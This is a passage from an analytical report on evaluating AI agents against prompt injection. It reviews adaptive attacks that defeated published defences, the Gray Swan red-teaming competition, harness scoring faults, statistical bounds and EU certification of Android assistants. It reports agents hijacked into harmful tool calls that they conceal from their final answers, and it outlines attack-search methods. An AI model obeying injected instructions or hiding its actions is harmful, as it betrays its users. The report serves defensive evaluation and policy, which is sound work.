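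These 15 cases account for most of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Without the group chats, it would have failed in 3 of 154 cases, or about 2 per cent. A developer who saw only the total might look for a better model, when the obvious first step would be to correct the label in the harness. The repository attacks are serious, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence and repeated the attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex. The first layer checks for known patterns of injected instructions before the model reads the text. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The attack success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. On ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked 1.

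Zhao and colleagues caution that this is not general protection. They wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources in the test, such as the wallet, and reran the same attacks without adapting them to the defence. The zero also includes calls that the rules sent to a person, so it holds only if that person refuses them. The low number of interruptions is encouraging, but many of the tools in the ordinary tasks were outside the custom rules, so an agent with more sensitive accounts would probably interrupt its user more often.

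### Why fixed attacks mislead

Once a set of attacks is public, developers can build defences that stop exactly those attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that all use template attacks not tailored to the task. The benchmarks' user tasks are also unusually simple, because the agent's next step typically depends only on the user's first request. A task such as paying a plumber is harder to protect, because the agent has to act on the contents of the invoice.

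CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, reports tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks. The success rate rose from 11 per cent for the best standard attack to 81 per cent for the best new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The model is long out of date, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't indicate how vulnerable current agents are, but the standard attacks greatly understated the vulnerability of the agent tested.

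Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One of the researchers' methods was a search program that repeats four steps: propose some attack texts, run them against the defended system, score the results, and revise the most promising texts. Its results on defences against prompt injection include:

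| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instruction | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injected text | Over 90% |
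| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. The search program got past MELON with texts that triggered a harmful tool call only in the real run. A different program, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

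Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a criminal might lack, including ample computing power and, for attacks on detectors, access to the detector's confidence about each text. This is reasonable for testing whether a defence can be a security boundary, but it makes the percentages a poor forecast of everyday attacks. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text. The study did not test designs such as CaMeL and Fides, in which ordinary code restricts what a misled model can do.

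Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite each tool result without suspicious content. It stopped every AgentDojo attack when GPT-4o ran the agent. The researchers then tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, first disguising the instructions as harmless background data and then letting a model revise the attacks over ten rounds. Together these attacks succeeded in 30 per cent of cases. The attack success rate against PromptArmor, a competing filter, rose from 8 per cent with the standard attacks to 75.5 per cent with all three kinds. The paper's abstract says the simple defence achieves "perfect security" on the public benchmarks. That describes the scores fairly, but such high scores are a good reason to suspect that the benchmarks' attacks may be too weak.

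### The Gray Swan competition

Human attackers often find weaknesses that programs miss. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while a group of human competitors together succeeded in every case.

Gray Swan, the security firm behind the Shade attack program, held a three-week public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model at least once. To win, a participant generally had to make the agent perform a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the tool calls and a model judged the answer.

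*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate until the competition ended, so participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas.

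The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try a text, see the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2 per cent of all 271,588 attempts, but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submitted for judging. Comparing one study's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission would therefore be misleading.

Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because a determined criminal group could spend more than three weeks on one valuable target and might steal far more than the $40,000 offered in prizes.

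After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. No attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A tester should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models, because attacks taken from weaker models can make a strong model look safer than it is.

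The choice of attacker also complicates comparisons between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Shade inserted injections into 85 recorded agent sessions. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade's attacks may be less effective on other models simply because nobody optimised them for those models.

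Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The company sells testing and monitoring services, so it benefits from concern about the results, but CAISI and the UK institute receive the full data and can check the results.

### Faults in the test software

A test can go wrong even with good attacks, because the harness that runs it is itself a complicated program. Shaw audited one benchmark and found four faults, none of which caused an error message:

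| Fault | How it distorts the result | How to detect or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness does not deliver the planted text | The agent seems to resist an attack it never received | Search the recorded prompt for the text |
| Any use of a certain tool counts as a successful attack | Honest work looks like a hijacking | Check the call's arguments, such as the recipient |
| Missing files and failed tool calls count as refusals | A defence seems to block legitimate work | Run the same tasks without the defence |
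| The harness saves only percentages | Nobody can find the other faults | Save every call, result and decision |

Any defence looks effective if the attack text is never delivered. In the audited benchmark, the harness failed to deliver 39 of the 43 texts because it recognised only four exact descriptions of where to put them. It ran those cases anyway with whatever was in the shared test data, so dozens of supposedly different attacks were repetitions of a single crude one.

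Scoring attacks by which tools the agent calls, without checking the arguments, can inflate the attack success rate. Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to email a receipt to their accountant, and the attacker wants it to email the bank's messages to a stranger. Both tasks use the mail tool, so a scoring program that checks only the tool name would count the email to the accountant as a successful attack. When Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs both ways, the attack success rate was 21.7 per cent by tool name and 1.2 per cent by arguments.

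Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time in the old benchmark. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 cases and never obeyed it. The two versions used largely different attacks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring error. Shaw also warns that a model that resists these fixed attacks may still be vulnerable to cruder ones or to an attacker who adapts.

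A model can also appear secure because it can't use tools. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tests of tool calling. It could not have carried out an attacker's instructions either, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable instead of reporting a low attack success rate.

Small samples can also make a defence look better than it is. GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed 1 of the 43 attacks without a defence, and none with a filter that offered only the tools the request seemed to need. Reporting that the filter eliminated successful attacks would be accurate but misleading, because the difference is a single run. Shaw calculates that a tester would need 62 attacks with a defence and 62 without it to reliably detect even a drop in the success rate from 60 to 35 per cent.

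### What a clean result can establish

Suppose the tester sends the invoice agent 300 attacks and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the tester sets that chance to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
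```

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. An attack success rate of 1 per cent may sound low, but as with the filter that misses 1 injection in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The table repeats both calculations for other test sizes:

| Attempts in the test, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
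|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Most real attempts are not independent. Sending one email 300 times gives good evidence about that email but very little about any other. Most of the LivePI cases combine the same ten techniques with the same five goals, so the 169 cases provide less information than 169 unrelated attacks would.

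CAISI's results from repeated attempts were as uneven as those in Anthropic's coding test. CAISI tried each of five attacker goals 25 times. The average success rate rose only from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25, because some goals stayed difficult however often CAISI tried. The simple formula can therefore overstate how much an attacker gains by repeating the same attack.

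For an attacker who adapts, the formula errs in the more dangerous direction. Let p(x) be the chance that the attack text x succeeds. The tester and the attacker are interested in different quantities:

```
tester's estimate:       the average of p(x) over the texts in the test
attacker's success rate: p(x) for the best text the attacker can find
```

If one wording in 1,000 always works and the others never do, a tester who tries 300 wordings at random has about a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the one that works, and will then report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate. That bound is correct for randomly chosen wordings, but an attacker who finds the working one will succeed with every email.

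An attacker can develop a working injection on their own account or, as the transferred attacks in the Gray Swan competition suggest, on another model, and then send the victim a single email. Limiting the number of messages from one sender would not stop this.

A tester with full knowledge of the defence can get closer to the attacker's success rate by using the available attempts to improve the best attacks. If these attacks still fail, the tester can report how much effort went into the search, but no formula converts that effort into an upper bound on the attacker's success rate.

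To test rules written in ordinary code, it is better to replace the model with a script, as suggested for browsers. The tester then doesn't have to find an email that persuades the model, and can concentrate on unusual arguments and bugs in the rule.

### When results expire

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, harness, tools and prompts. In its January request for information, NIST asked how much the effectiveness of security controls varies when any of these change. Published tests suggest that even small changes can matter:

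- **Model settings.** In the competition's reruns, Kimi K2 fell for 30 per cent of the attacks when it reasoned before answering and 35 per cent when it did not.
- **Prompts.** In the AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, repeating the user's request after each tool result cut the success rate of a standard attack on GPT-4o from 57.7 to 27.8 per cent. A developer who later removed the repetition to save tokens would probably lose that protection.
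- **Harness.** The role that OpenClaw gave to group messages was enough to make every group-chat attack succeed.
- **Tools.** An agent that passed its tests without web access gains a new way to leak data when the developer adds a browser.

The model's name alone may not identify what the tester examined. In Anthropic's coding test, for instance, an older model answered most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. The test record should include the exact model that answered each request, its settings, the full prompt, the tool descriptions, and the versions of the harness and the attack set. Without this record, an outside assessor cannot tell whether a result applies to the product on sale.

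Test results can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers improve. For example, the Shade attacker became more effective against Claude Opus 5 after further training.

Developers can rerun their saved attacks automatically after every change, as they do with other software tests. For the invoice agent, this could mean sending it a few hundred emails each time the developer edits the prompt or installs a new version of the mail tool. Saved attacks show whether an old weakness has returned, but to find new weaknesses the developer needs people or programs to try new attacks on the changed agent.

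## Certifying an agent: what an outside assessor can and cannot verify

A certifier has to turn the evidence into a yes or no, even when the test results come with qualifications that a developer could work with. In the European Union, certification may soon determine which AI assistants can operate other apps on an Android phone. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to Android features that had been available almost exclusively to Gemini. Google may require a certificate for the most powerful features.

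### What Google has to open

The Commission acted under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. The article requires Google to give other companies' AI services the same access to Android's features as its own services have. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features:

| Purpose | Feature | May Google require a certificate? |
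|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Starting the assistant | Constant listening for a wake word | No |
| Understanding the context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Understanding the context | Context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Understanding the context | Ambient data, meaning live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
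| Acting | Structured integration with apps, such as App Functions | Yes |
| Acting | Screen automation through Computer Control | Yes |
| Acting | System integration, such as changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Computing resources | Google's models on the phone | No |
| Computing resources | The assistant's own models on the phone | No |
| Computing resources | Running in the background | No |

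Google has to open these features free of charge and on Android phones from every manufacturer. Users decide which assistants may use them.

To pay the plumber, a rival assistant would need at least one of the restricted features. Google must make Gmail available through structured integration, so the assistant could search for the invoice without operating Gmail's screen. The bank can choose whether to offer a payment function, and if it doesn't, the assistant would need screen automation.

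Surprisingly, the restricted features do not include ambient data. An assistant without a certificate could read an invoice or a bank statement on the screen if the user consents. If it also has an internet connection, as most apps do, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object to this exception on behalf of Google's Android security team. They warn of "hidden" access to microphones and screens, although the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness as for Google's own services. Their underlying objection still seems right, because a user who knows that an assistant can see the screen cannot tell whether it will follow an instruction displayed there.

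### Who certifies, and when

Google writes the eligibility conditions, which must be objective and non-discriminatory. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants. The timetable is short:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for consultation.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
- The certifier has four weeks from receiving an application to finish the assessment.
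- By 1 August 2027, Google must open the features, as part of Android 18. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

A company that applies on the first day should therefore have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the final deadline for access.

Paragraphs 120 to 137 of the Commission's published measures (case DMA.100220) describe the certification scheme. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, quotes several conditions from paragraph 125. Google can require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" for interpreting the user's intent and acting on it autonomously. The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have processes to monitor the assistant's resilience.

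According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. The commentary criticises the Commission for not specifying how strong this evidence must be, and notes that Google's earlier systems for disabling apps remotely have produced false alarms.

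The quoted wording fits a malicious assistant better than an honest one with a newly discovered weakness. Suppose a researcher publishes an injection that makes a certified assistant forward its users' mail. The attacker, not the assistant's developer, is engaging in the harmful practice, but the assistant's access still needs to stop quickly. Google should state in its terms whether this justifies a suspension and what the developer has to show to end it.

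Kleidermacher and Liderman think Google has too little control. They complain that independent certifiers could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google and the phone makers to make the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation. "Without any oversight" seems exaggerated, since Google would choose the certifiers and could suspend an assistant later, but Google might not countersign each certificate.

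They also report that users must be able to bypass the certification requirement and give any app features such as screen automation. A scammer could then persuade a victim to approve a malicious assistant that never applied for a certificate. An agent that is refused a certificate may still be able to reach other apps, because it could ask the user to turn on an accessibility service if the app store's rules allow this. The service would give it broader access than Computer Control does.

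### What "adequately hardened" could mean

The hardening condition is the most relevant to prompt injection, but the quoted text gives no measure for it. Wolters Kluwer contrasts it with a permission scope, which the Commission could check directly. A certifier would have to judge whether the hardening is adequate, and Google would define "hardening" for companies that compete with Gemini.

The Commission has been more precise in other cases. When it ordered Apple in 2025 to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, it specified speed and delay for one type of Wi-Fi connection, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*. An attack success rate is harder to specify because it depends on the attacker, so a limit means little unless the terms name the attacker. In Anthropic's coding test, Claude Opus 5 would have met a 5 per cent limit against the original Shade attacker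 but far exceeded it against the stronger one.

The number of attacks matters too. Suppose the terms allow one successful attack per hundred. The table shows how often two assistants would pass if every attack were independent:

| Assistant's true attack success rate | Passes a test of 100 attacks, with at most 1 success | Passes a test of 1,000 attacks, with at most 10 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 99% |
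| 2% | 40% | 1% |

With 100 attacks, an assistant twice as vulnerable as the limit allows would pass 40 per cent of the time. Its developer could apply again after failing, unless the terms limit retests. The larger test distinguishes the two assistants much better, but only for the attacks it includes.

The choice of attacks could also favour Google's own product. Hansen (2025), testifying for Google before a US congressional committee, said that the company had fine-tuned Gemini on injections from its automated attack program. If the certification test used the same program, Gemini would have an advantage over rivals that had not been trained on its attacks. Independent certifiers could reduce this advantage by writing new attacks, running them on both Gemini and the rival agent, and publishing both results. The rival could then see whether Google was holding other agents to a stricter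 standard than Gemini.

To make the condition testable, Google's draft terms would have to state what the attacker knows, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. They should also set a minimum completion rate for ordinary tasks. Separate conditions could cover rules enforced in code, such as one that stops the model from adding a payee. An assessor can check these rules even if nobody agrees on an acceptable attack success rate.

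### The case for screening first

The Commission's April draft had no such certification scheme. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* proposed equal access for all apps, including those that users install themselves. The final decision gives Google more control and more time.

The main argument for screening is that users cannot easily test an assistant themselves, and one injected instruction can do harm before anyone notices. DEKRA's *AI Agents for Security in Mobile Ecosystems* (2026) recommends defining the safeguards for each feature, verifying them independently, and only then opening the feature. DEKRA sells testing and certification, so it would profit from this approach, but the argument doesn't depend on its neutrality. In the studies described earlier, users shared unnecessary data and approved dangerous actions,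 so their consent alone is weak protection.

Screening also lets a powerful company obstruct its competitors. A Bruegel working paper, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), defends the April draft by arguing that these features determine whether an assistant can work well on Android. Four of the five restricted features let an assistant act or give it information about the user's apps and situation. The fifth, system integration, lets it change settings. A rival without these features could answer questions but would struggle to compete with Gemini as an agent.

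In the Apple case, the Commission had rejected this kind of discretion. It said that a gatekeeper, the DMA's term for a company that runs a dominant platform, could not decide which other companies benefit from access, and that trust was too subjective a reason for refusing them. Wolters Kluwer calls the change a contradiction, but suggests that the Commission may see agents as riskier than the connected devices in that case. This distinction is reasonable because an agent, unlike a headset, might act on a hostile email it receives.

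The companies' positions match their interests. Apple (2026), which has to open its own system under the same article, told the Commission that the draft created unjustifiable privacy and security risks. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that phone makers already vet the assistants that get powerful permissions. This vetting is also a business arrangement, so a small developer without a phone maker as a partner may never get the chance to pass it. Twelve security specialists co-signed the later post by Kleidermacher and Liderman, which calls for the Commission to consult experts. Several of the twelve work for testing or certification companies, including DEKRA.

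Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, rejected Google's warnings the day after the decision (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google still has to publish its draft terms by February unless the court intervenes. The decision is binding, but the Commission would need a separate investigation to fine Google for ignoring it, because specification proceedings do not provide for fines (European Commission, 2026, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*).

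Screening before access seems justified for the five restricted features, but Google should not be the only judge. Publishing the test methods and the reasons for each refusal would make abuse easier to detect. However, the final decision requires less disclosure than the draft did. Wolters Kluwer notes that the draft required Google to prepare all its implementation reports for publication, while the final version requires this automatically only for the last report on each feature.

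### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements sold in the EU, including phones and downloadable software. Manufacturers must design products securely, limit the ways they can be attacked, and deal with vulnerabilities. They must show that a product meets the requirements before it can carry the CE mark.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Google must open Android's features by 1 August 2027, so rival assistants could use them for more than four months before those duties apply.

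DEKRA sees a direct conflict between the two laws, because the DMA opens powerful features to outside agents while the CRA is meant to minimise a device's exposure. The laws do conflict over a feature that is open to every app by default, but much less so if Android opens the feature only to an assistant the user has chosen, for apps the user has approved, and within limits the operating system enforces. The CRA does not require manufacturers to leave out every useful function that carries some risk.

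EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposes opening app-level access to everyone but requiring CRA certification for deep access to the system. Google would then no longer set the criteria. However, the CRA lets manufacturers assess most products themselves, so an assistant could conform without an outsider having examined it. The proposal would provide independent screening only if the EU also required an outside assessment for such assistants.

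The CRA also provides no measure of resistance to injection. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading of this could exclude almost every agent, since developers know that injected instructions sometimes work. Technical standards will have to specify how much of that risk a manufacturer may accept. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that ETSI's baseline standard for AI systems does not yet address the particular threats to agents. They use this to argue for more control by Google, but it also leaves Google without an agreed standard on which to base its own conditions.

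### Sorting requirements by how an assessor can verify them

An assessor can check some requirements by inspecting the code and settings. Others need tests whose results soon go out of date, and a few have no agreed measure. A certificate that combines them all in one verdict gives weak evidence the same authority as strong evidence.

| Kind of verification | Requirement | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
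| Inspection | Narrow permission scopes | The scopes of the tokens in use, and proof that the mail provider refuses requests outside them |
| Inspection | Allow lists for tools and destinations | The lists, the code that enforces them, and a review of what each destination does with a request |
| Inspection | Protected logs | Failed attempts to change or delete an entry with the agent's own credentials |
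| Tests that expire | Resistance to injected instructions | Complete records of runs with and without attacks, including the exact versions and the attacker's number of attempts |
| Tests that expire | Accuracy of injection detectors | Detection and false-alarm rates on realistic mail and web pages |
| No agreed measure | Fit with the user's intent | Difficult requests, the agent's actions, and separate judgements from several people |
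| No agreed measure | Meaningful approval | User studies with rare dangerous requests among many ordinary ones |
| No agreed measure | Minimal access for open-ended tasks | A reason for each permission, and records of how often the agent uses it |

### Inspecting code and settings

An assessor can inspect permission scopes, allow lists and log protection because ordinary code enforces them. The assessor reads each rule, then tests it with a script in place of the model. For the invoice agent, the script would try to fetch the bank's mail, add a payee and delete a log entry. The software should block all three.

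The assessor must examine the system that users get. Much of an assistant's harness may run on its developer's servers, and the app in the store may contain only some of the rules, so the assessor needs access to the server code and settings. The developer can also provide a signed fingerprint of the deployed version and notify the certifier when it changes. Without these measures, the developer could remove a spending limit the day after the assessment and keep the certificate.

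A correctly enforced rule can still be a bad rule, like the list of approved domains in EchoLeak. The assessor should therefore trace what can happen after each permitted call. For example, a certificate confirming that payments go only to saved payees should also state who can add a payee and how.

### Tests that need an expiry date

An assessor has to attack an agent to measure how often it will obey injected instructions, because no setting in the code shows this. Hansen told Congress that defending against injection requires "continuous and adaptive evaluation", which a one-off certificate cannot provide.

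Four weeks is also short for the first assessment, since participants in Gray Swan's competition were still finding new attacks after three weeks. The certifier could save time by asking the developer for its own test records, including the attacks that worked. It should then try to improve those attacks and add secret ones of its own, so that developers cannot train their models on the whole test.

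A useful certificate would name the model, the harness version, the attacks tested and the test date, and give the measured rates instead of only a pass. It could expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or adds a tool that can send data out. Six months is arbitrary, but a certificate without an end date would be worse.

Frequent assessments would be expensive, especially for small developers. Relying more on rules that an assessor can inspect could reduce the cost. If the harness prevents an agent from sending mail or adding payees, a new model does not bring those risks back, and the assessor can focus the new tests on what the agent can still do.

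### Requirements without an agreed measure

Paragraph 125 makes interpreting the user's intent a condition for access, but people may disagree about the right interpretation. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber, and the invoice is £10 above the quote. Some users would want it to pay, while others would want to be asked first. An assessor can collect such cases, have several people judge each one independently, and report how often they agree. If the judges are divided, the agent's score depends mainly on whose preferences the assessor chose.

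An assessor can inspect an approval screen to confirm that it shows the exact payee and amount. It is much harder to establish whether the user makes a real decision. A study can test users with occasional dangerous requests, but there is no agreed standard for what share of those requests they should refuse. The assessor can report the refusal rate and check that a hard limit still applies after a user approves something by mistake.

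For an open-ended task such as "look after my email", the minimum access an agent needs depends on emails that have not yet arrived. The assessor can ask the developer to justify each permission, remove permissions one at a time as in Aletheia, and compare what the agent was allowed to do over a month with what it did. A permission that went unused for a month is worth questioning, but the agent may still need it for a yearly tax bill. The developer could remove it and have the agent request it again when the bill arrives, which would give the assessor a specific request to check.
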